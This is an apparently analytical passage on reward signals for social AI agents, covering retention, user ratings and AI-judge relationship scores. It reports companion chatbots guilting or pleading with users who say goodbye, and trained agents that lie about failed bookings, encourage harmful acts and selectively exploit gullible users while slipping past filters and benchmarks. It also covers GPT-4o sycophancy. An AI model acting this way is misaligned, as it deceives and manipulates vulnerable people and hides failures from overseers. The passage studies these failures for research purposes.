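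The study covered people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. The aim was to find behaviour that came before a lasting increase in use, defined as at least three active days in each of the following two weeks. About 4% of these people reached that level. Given one person who did and one who did not, the prediction model rated the first as more likely to do so 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

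Saving images and following chains of related images were good signs. Skimming many topics also looked like a good sign, but it became a bad one once the researchers accounted for how many images each person had seen.

Pinterest turned these findings into rewards. One of them credits a recommendation with useful actions later in the same session, such as downloads or saves:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

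Here r₁ is the value of the user's next action, r₂ the value of the one after that, and γ the discount factor. The ranking system adds the predicted reward to its predictions of immediate actions, with a weight for each. In A/B tests, a version based on downloads and screenshots increased sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. These effects are small but apply to a very large number of people.

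Another reward penalised images that people opened and abandoned within a second. Average results improved at first, but over a longer period engagement and retention fell among less active users. Wang and colleagues shortened the limit to half a second for these users, and the trends then stayed positive for both less active and more active users. Measuring retention was useful here because it revealed a harm that the average had hidden. A companion app could look for the same problem by tracking isolated users separately.

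However, every measure of success in this work is a measure of use, including sessions, time spent and active users. The evidence that longer sessions lead to quicker returns is observational, and people who like Pinterest would probably stay longer and return sooner anyway. New software also cut the time needed to turn a reward idea into an experiment from about three weeks to two days. Faster testing lets a company select more quickly for whatever raises its figures, including unintended effects.

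### When the score is named after the goal

Facebook turned a relationship goal into a weighted count of interactions. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal published the weights in September 2021, using leaked internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment or message 30 points. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how the people were connected.

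Under these weights, a holiday photo with 100 likes scores 100 points, while a post that starts an argument with ten long comments scores 300. According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were moving towards outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. Facebook's engineers had written the weights by hand, without being told to reward anger. People posted angrier content because they learned that the formula rewarded it, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

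In spring 2020 Facebook removed the formula's boost for content likely to be reshared widely, but only for civic and health topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want a broader change if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, so the company was judging changes to the formula by the same score that was in dispute. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had also cut the weight of the angry reaction from five likes to four in 2018, and to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that Facebook had a team to deal with this.

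In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) trained a language model to be good-humoured while it worked through office tasks with a simulated partner. The evaluation score is called "certified retention", but it does not measure whether anyone returns. It multiplies together measures of staying on topic, avoiding repetition and passing format checks, and a bonus for laughter predicted by another model. The training reward added similar components instead of multiplying them.

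In the final run, the combined score rose from 0.65 to 0.74, and conversations scoring zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. The drop in zero scores accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain. The humour component rose by 0.009, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. A developer who read only the combined score might conclude that the model had become much funnier.

Larson also tested the scorer for ways to cheat. Adding "Haha!" to a reply raised the audience model's log-probability of laughter by 6.36 on average, equivalent to multiplying the probability by almost 600. The trained model did not discover this loophole. Removing laughter from both speakers' messages before scoring closed most of it, although a few emoji still worked.

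### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A goodbye marks the moment when an app is about to lose a user's attention. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that people said goodbye in about 11–23% of conversations in three datasets, and more often in longer conversations.

The researchers then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with each companion and then sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies per app and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic, identifying six. These included guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and descriptions of physically holding the user back.

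The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none. Only the replies came from real products, although the abstract calls these "real farewells", and each reply followed a very short conversation. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how the apps treat new users than of how they treat someone after a year.

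De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion responded with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and each person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults imagined using a fictional app, read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines results from both experiments.

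| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

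All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, but enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages but not why they stayed longer, which may be because angry people sent short replies telling the chatbot off. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Training for engagement would still reward the chatbot for those messages.

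A reward based on engagement over the next ten minutes would favour all five tactics. A retention reward might discourage grabbing and pleading, since both made people much more likely to say they would quit. It would do little to discourage the "one more thing" message, which kept people longest without a detectable increase in their intention to leave. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas suggests that companies reconsider these tactics, or perhaps use only some of them. A company that chose which tactics to keep on commercial grounds would probably keep the least noticeable ones.

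The intention ratings are limited because people read a single message from an app they had never used, and repeated hooks might annoy them more. Participants in the chat experiment were also paid to take part and said goodbye when told to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone trying to get to bed.

The cause of the apps' behaviour is unknown. De Freitas and colleagues list training, developers' prompts and side effects of fine-tuning as possibilities. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave freely, but it differs from the other apps in both purpose and business model, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Chai had published a reward for longer conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics, which complicates the obvious explanation that such rewards cause the behaviour. However, its 2025 system may have been quite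 different from the one Irvine and colleagues tested. The companies could settle the question by sending the same farewells to their models before and after reward training.

### Levels, daily rewards and paywalls

The origin of other features is clearer because they are part of the app itself. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) in November 2025. They followed a script through sign-up, free use and a paid subscription, and recorded 276 design choices that benefit the company at the user's expense. Some of these were judgement calls, and each app's two reviewers disagreed most about where ordinary marketing ends and manipulation begins.

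Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day. All three also had levels for the user's relationship with a character, and reaching a new level could unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Linky placed its daily reward on the subscription screen, so people collecting it would also see the prices. Developers built these mechanisms into the products, so reward training isn't needed to explain them, and changing a model's reward would not remove them.

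Coins and levels in a companion app would affect any reward based on usage. If someone opens the app to collect coins, the log records a return visit, and a model trained on retention may attribute that visit to whatever the companion said the day before. Coins and levels also count as investments in the investment model of commitment, because a user would lose them by leaving.

Rauh and colleagues also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky and Replika asked for reasons, while HiWaifu's character was slightly reproachful but walked away. Each reply is a single message, so it shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is. As with the goodbye messages, the origin of the behaviour is unknown.

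### Sixteen people in relationships with AI

Short tests cannot show how a relationship develops over months. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with an AI companion, nearly all aged 18 to 25. Thirteen shared parts of their chat histories. Some used companion apps and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT.

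Participants described companions that ended almost every message with a question, asked for constant reassurance or became jealous. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. Another woman said that her AI boyfriend would get angry and block her, and that she used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more. In the most serious case, a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship.

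Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly". Their interviews and chat excerpts show what users experienced, but cannot show why a model wrote a particular message. The companion that threatened suicide was a character made by another user and based on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the character's description. The company must have built the limit on free messages into the product, but that does not show that it made the companion start arguments to use up the limit.

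Participants chose which conversations to share, and some had already posted about their relationships online, so the study can help identify possible harms but cannot estimate how common they are. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues) connects similar behaviour to ways of making money. For example, a companion that asks for care could encourage users to buy it virtual gifts. The paper appears to draw on some of the same interviews, so it is more useful as an account of the incentives than as independent evidence.

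### A simulation of loneliness

A simulation can show how a reward shapes an agent's behavior, because the researcher controls everything else. In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulate a person whose loneliness changes over time. In their simulation, comfort gives immediate relief, but repeated comfort does harm that accumulates. They compare agents trained on engagement with agents trained on the person's long-term well-being.

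The agents trained on engagement learned to provide immediate relief without improving the person's underlying state. Because the reward produced this behaviour, the simulation is more direct evidence about training than the audits of companion apps are. But the researchers designed the simulated person to be harmed by repeated comfort. If they had assumed that comfort gives lonely people the confidence to see friends, the two rewards might have favoured much the same behaviour. The simulation shows that an agent can learn to exploit this vulnerability where it exists, but trials are needed to find out whether comfort from an AI companion harms real people.

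### When is retention a fair signal?

People often return to things that benefit them. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas points out that we keep going back to a good friend, and contrasts this with an abusive relationship or a needy person who demands constant attention. A defender of retention rewards could add that users know their own lives better than a developer does. Choosing to come back every week for a year is arguably better evidence of benefit than a rating given in a few seconds.

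Chai's experiment partly supports this defence. Selecting replies that users were less likely to replace hardly lengthened conversations, but substantially increased the number of people who came back. This looks more like people returning to a chatbot they preferred than being trapped in long conversations. However, Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether returning users were better off, so the result is evidence of preference, not of benefit.

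Retention is better evidence that users want what the agent offers when they can leave easily. This means they can take their history elsewhere, have no streak to lose, and aren't pressured to stay when they say goodbye. Visits that follow a notification or a daily reward should count for less. Developers can estimate how much these prompts affect retention by turning them off for a random group of users and seeing how many still return.

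What retention indicates also depends on what the agent is for. Suppose two counselling agents each start with 100 users. The first helps 60 of them well enough that they stop needing it and leave, and the other 40 stay. The second does the same for only 20, and the other 80 stay. Measured by retention, the second agent looks twice as good. For a service that is supposed to end, asking why people left and whether they would come back with a new problem would be more informative. A language-practice partner or an interactive story has no such endpoint, so regular use is easier to interpret as satisfaction.

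Retention works better as a warning than as a reward. If people who still need help stop using an agent, something is probably wrong with it. If more people stay, the agent may have become more helpful or harder to leave, and a developer cannot tell which from the logs alone.

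## Rewards from user approval

Usage logs don't show why people keep using an agent. Approval rewards avoid some of this ambiguity because users rate the agent's replies. These ratings cost a company almost nothing, and they come from the people the agent is supposed to help. But the agent has just been talking to those people, so it can tailor its replies to what each of them tends to rate highly.

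### How a heart becomes a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions. Users of the company's assistant left a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages, so the researchers built a set of a million replies in which 10% had hearts and trained a small model to predict whether a reply would get one. They counted replies without a heart as negative examples, although most people who leave no reaction probably have no complaint.

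The researchers then used the predicted chance of a heart as one of three rewards for training a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and varied the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
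| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the main uses of a social agent.

The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes did so several times in a row when a user's messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, whereas an engagement reward would have encouraged more of them.

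Another team at Meta decided not to use such predictions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found several biases in models that predict a thumbs-up. Users often ignore a clarifying question and rate the final answer, so these models favour long answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. In addition, the models rely too much on how satisfied the user already seemed and too little on the latest reply. The team used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies for the training data, and took its main reward from trained annotators.

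### What the agent knows about its judge

A paid annotator usually rates a conversation between the agent and somebody else. The agent knows nothing about this annotator, so training can only teach it tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal a good deal about themselves while talking, and an agent with memory may know much more. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) argues that this makes user ratings easier to game, because the agent can learn a different strategy for each kind of person. The difference is smaller when annotators chat with the agent themselves, because they also reveal something about themselves.

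Williams and colleagues call a user gameable if an agent can get good feedback from them by behaving harmfully. A user may want support for a bad decision, or may rate advice before its consequences appear. Even a careful user may not see everything the agent did, such as its actions in a booking system. Some users may deliberately reward harmful behaviour. Annotators have some of these weaknesses too, but the agent cannot tell which weaknesses a particular annotator has.

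### Training on gameable users

To find out what an agent would learn from such users, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on simulated feedback. Training ran in rounds:

1. The agent replied to simulated users who had different problems and requests.
2. Another language model predicted how satisfied each user would be.
3. The researchers treated the highest-rated conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated as thumbs-down examples.
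4. They trained the agent on these examples using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only single examples labelled good or bad, not pairs of replies to the same prompt.
5. The updated agent then started the next round.

The four tasks rewarded different kinds of harmful behaviour.

| Task | What earned good ratings | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
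| Booking assistance | Not admitting that a booking had failed | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Action advice | The user trying something harmful for the first time and enjoying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the agent almost always behaved well, apart from some bad advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The agent found this behaviour by trying small variations on its own replies, so nobody had to show it how to manipulate people. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed similar changes.

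In the action advice task, users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the agent more highly, a setup that Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The booking task is more plausible because no user could see that the booking had failed, so even a sensible, independent person would have believed the lie.

The researchers also gave one trained agent a private space to reason before it replied. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. This reasoning may not reflect how the agent chose its replies, so it is weak evidence of intent. But it suggests that a developer who reads the reasoning could find a harmful reply explained as concern for the user. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) used a similar training method to study this motivated reasoning further.

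### When only 2% of users are gameable

Most people who seek help with an addiction would not reward an agent for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy task with a mixture of users, only some of whom were "gameable", meaning that they would reward such encouragement. Gameable users had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It still did so in a version of the experiment where it was not told that these users were gullible.

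A small group of users can matter. For example, suppose that 98 out of 100 users rate honest advice at 8 and harmful encouragement at 2, and the other two give the opposite ratings.

| Policy | Total rating from 100 users | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 788 | 7.88 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 212 | 2.12 |
| Honest advice for 98, encouragement for 2 | 800 | 8.00 |

If the agent had to treat everyone alike, harming users would lose it more reward from the majority than it gained from the two gameable users. An agent that can tell them apart earns the most by harming only those two. A developer would see the average rise by 0.12 points and might reasonably take this for a small improvement in the service. Reading a random sample of 50 conversations would not help much, since on average only one would be with a gameable user.

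Personalisation is often cited as an advantage of user feedback. In this case, the ratings rewarded the agent for personalising its replies, and it did so in a way that resembled a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue.

### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues were surprised by how little their attempts to fix the problem achieved. They first mixed examples from two publicly available safety datasets into each round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix. Adding general examples of good conduct does not stop a model from earning a better rating by encouraging a gameable user.

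The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. One version of the filter used a general instruction to identify harm, and another used a set of written principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. The fourth used the general instruction but kept the harmful conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining their features did not reliably combine their benefits.

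In the booking task, the filter stopped the agent from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but users still gave poor ratings when it admitted an error. The agent's remaining way to get a good rating was to talk the user out of the booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter often let this through because the question looked like ordinary advice. This tactic is also harder for users to detect than a false confirmation, which they would discover at the airport. If they decide to stay home, they may never learn that the booking system had failed.

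Filtering had a different weakness in therapy talk and political questions. The filter removed most of the harmful replies, but the agent still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. Each conversation in the training data could look acceptable on its own while those closest to being harmful still received higher ratings.

Standard tests did not reliably reveal the damage. After training, the agents often scored about the same as before on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark. When 2% of users were gameable, the difference from the original model disappeared. Benchmark questions rarely resemble a message from a dependent user who wants permission to take drugs, so they do not trigger the behavior the agent has learned for such users. Adding safety data improved the benchmark results without removing the harm in therapy conversations, so a developer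 who relied on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the safety training had worked.

Checking the agent's replies to the kinds of users it was trained with is more informative. A language model could identify the harmful replies in therapy talk and political questions this way, although it often missed the subtler ones in the other two tasks. Outside evaluators cannot easily run this check because they lack the developer's training conversations.

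### Limits and a later test on more models

These experiments used no real users, so the results depend on how well another language model simulated their reactions. Williams and colleagues did not test their agents on people because of cost and ethical problems. They argue that the simulation only has to be realistic for a small minority of users, given their result with 2% of users. That is a fair defence of the therapy task, but it does not show how large this minority is or how easily an agent could recognise its members in practice.

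The conversations also lasted only one or two steps. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. The study therefore provides evidence about influence that improves a rating almost immediately. It did not test slower influence, in which an agent accepts poor ratings for weeks while it changes the person who gives them.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the tasks with 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers used GRPO, a common training method that compares several replies to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. They measured how much more harmful each model's replies were to gameable users than to the others.

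Larger models were safer in one task and more harmful in the other two. The rank correlation between model size and harmful exploitation was −0.84 in therapy talk, +0.81 in action advice and +0.72 in political questions. Therapy talk and action advice both involve someone considering a harmful act, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step to find out why the trends differed. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The results came close to those of therapy talk once the researchers also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to respond better to a clear warning that someone is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone.

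In therapy talk, safety training provided much of the protection against exploitative behaviour. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. But a model's behaviour before reward training poorly predicted what it would learn. Three models from the same family initially treated gameable and other users alike, yet one became more exploitative than smaller models in the family. Sycophancy scores predicted the harm well in action advice but not in therapy talk, so a developer cannot use one benchmark to decide which model is safe to train on ratings.

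Simulated users also rewarded some harmless habits, such as asking the user questions, so an agent could raise its score without doing harm. This suggests that harmful behavior is less inevitable than it seemed from the 2024 results alone. Ratings that can be gamed reward harmful strategies, but whether an agent finds those strategies depends on its starting habits, its instructions and the training method. All of these models are small by current standards, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

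### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained a much larger model, GPT-4o, with a reward based on real users' ratings. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing this update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse,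 though it had no evidence that memory did so in general. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally gave good results, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because of the positive response from users.

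*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a more detailed account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, had done best in the A/B tests. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Before the release, according to three employees, this team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, people warned the company, but it gave more weight to the metrics.

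Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams later concluded they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This fits the simulated experiments but is weaker evidence about causes, because the company changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with and without the new signal. The March version that OpenAI restored was also an imperfect baseline, because it was among the "last couple of" updates that the chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic.

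Most of the changes OpenAI announced concerned how it tests and approves models. It added sycophancy tests to the release process and promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first and explain known limitations when it releases an update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

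Companies still have a commercial reason to please users, even with better tests. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated people less and challenged delusional thinking more. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can take ratings out of the training reward and still use popularity to decide which model to keep.

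### Harmful conversations that users liked

The simulations show what an agent can learn from gameable ratings, but not how real people rate conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic researchers, studied this using conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone: giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgements with the assistant's, or leading them to hand over personal decisions and actions. In one pattern of the third kind, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word, following instructions on how many hours to wait before replying.

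The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of risk and looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret. It then summarised groups of similar conversations, which let the researchers study patterns without publishing anyone's messages. This method is accurate enough for rough estimates. The stronger model's grades were within one level of human grades in over 95% of test cases, and the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations.

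Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 a day. In these cases, the assistant often confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy or had a divine identity. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% in software development. An average across all uses would therefore greatly understate the risk for a companion or counselling agent.

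These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted in ways that conflicted with their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message written by the assistant and then said it did not sound like them. The real rates are probably higher, because many people would not return to the same conversation to report what happened.

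Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and the pattern was similar across topics. Conversations in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs also did better than average, since people who still hold a false belief have no reason to complain about it. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that someone had acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that was not their own. Those signs often included regret, which probably explains the low ratings.

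The comparison does not prove that the risky replies caused the higher ratings. People who want validation may rate everything generously, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. People who choose to leave ratings also differ from other users. Still, whatever caused the higher ratings, a developer who trained on them would have rewarded risky conversations more often than average conversations.

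Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's own reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, showed this preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from an assistant, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. This neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering replies by much, a safer result than the raw ratings would suggest. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

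### What approval gets right

Approval also carries information about helpfulness, and developers who ignore it would miss many ordinary failures. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, and that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts went with 8% higher odds of returning, which would raise a 50% chance to about 52%. Nie and colleagues found that predicted thumbs-ups usually matched their annotators' preferences about which version of a model was better.

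The GPT-4o episode partly supports this defence. Users' public complaints exposed the sycophancy within days, after the company's offline tests had missed it. A comparison of average ratings did not reveal what the most critical users had noticed. Written complaints, and ratings collected after the novelty has worn off, may therefore be more useful than a larger number of instant reactions.

Ratings are most reliable before an agent has trained on them. Han and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual hearts for ten versions of the chatbot, but they had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts. When they did train for hearts, users gave more of them, as predicted, but the helpfulness score fell, so more hearts no longer indicated more help.

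Even negative ratings can stop revealing failures in this way. In the booking task, poor ratings at first identified conversations in which a booking had failed. Once the agent had learned to hide the failures, the poor ratings disappeared, although bookings still failed. A developer can catch this by comparing the ratings with the booking system's records, which the agent cannot change by choosing different words. This check is unavailable for most of what matters in a friendship or a course of counselling, because there is no such record.

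## Relationship scores from simulated partners and AI judges

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, which is only loosely related to how a relationship is going. Some developers therefore reward agents for the quality of the relationship. They cannot ask thousands of people how close they feel to an agent after every training conversation, so they rely on simulated partners and AI judges.

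### The SOTOPIA environment

SOTOPIA is a role-playing environment for language models. Two agents each receive a character and a private goal, and then they talk. The 90 scenarios cover negotiation, persuasion, collaboration and adapting to another person's needs, and 14 of them form a harder test. An AI judge then reads the conversation and scores each agent on seven scales, including goal completion (0 to 10), new knowledge (0 to 10), secret-keeping (−10 to 0) and relationship (−5 to 5).

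For the relationship score, the judge considers what the two characters meant to each other beforehand and whether the conversation brought them closer. A positive score means the relationship improved, a negative score means it got worse, and 0 means it did not change significantly. The judge also considers effects on the agent's reputation or social status.

The instructions for human raters in *Sotopia-RL* include an example in which Donovan wants his friend Noah to watch a comedy with him. He gives reasons and offers to buy Noah a bubble tea, and Noah agrees. Donovan gets 9 for his goal and −1 for money. He gets 3 for the relationship because the two friends settled their disagreement respectfully. The scale covers only this conversation, so the score cannot reflect whether Noah later feels he gave in too easily.

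### From a conversation score to a reward for each message

A single score for a whole conversation tells an agent little about which of its messages helped. *Sotopia-RL* divides the credit with a simple formula:

r = G × A

Here G is the score for the whole conversation, A is the importance of one message on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is the reward for that message. GPT-4o assigns the importance after reading the full conversation. A message with two-thirds of the maximum importance gets a reward of 6 if the conversation scored 9 for goal completion, but only 2 if it scored 3.

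GPT-4o is instructed to consider how critical each message was to the result, "not the quality of the utterance itself", and it also takes the partner's responses into account. A message that worked because the partner misunderstood it can therefore score as high as one that worked because it was convincing.

The method repeats this calculation for relationship and knowledge, rescales each set of rewards to run from 0 to 1, and averages the three:

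reward = (goal + relationship + knowledge) / 3

The rescaling has to be done across many conversations, because rescaling within a single conversation would cancel out G. A reward model then learns to predict these averages from the conversation so far, and the agent trains on the reward model's predictions one message at a time.

Each training step looks at only one message, but GPT-4o labels that message after seeing what it led to. When GPT-4o labelled messages without seeing what came next, the trained agent scored 6.69 for goal completion, slightly below the 6.76 of an agent that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations. With hindsight in the labels, the trained agent scored 7.81. It was therefore learning from its messages' effects on the partner.

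The table shows results on the 14 harder scenarios, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Reward used in training | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Secret-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 | 0.00 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 | 0.00 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 | −0.01 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 | −0.26 |

Training on the relationship score alone raised goal completion about as much as training on the goal itself. This is encouraging if it means agents get further by treating people well. But *Sotopia-RL* includes the relationship score mainly because it improves goal completion, and an agent trained this way learns to be warm when warmth helps it reach its goal.

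The combined reward also made agents worse at keeping secrets. The drop was larger across all 90 scenarios, where the score fell from −0.09 with imitation to −0.61. None of the three rewards produced the drop alone. This may be because sharing a secret can bring people closer and give them new information, and nothing in the reward discourages it.

### Where AI judges and human raters disagree

Four human raters scored some of the conversations for goal completion, without knowing which training method had produced each agent. The comparison included Sotopia-π, an earlier method that trained the agent on its own best conversations.

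| Training method | AI judge | Human raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Sotopia-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

The judge's score and the human score rose by similar amounts from Sotopia-π to goal-only training (0.37 and 0.39). Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward, as Sotopia-RL does, raised the judge's score by another 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09, about 15% as much.

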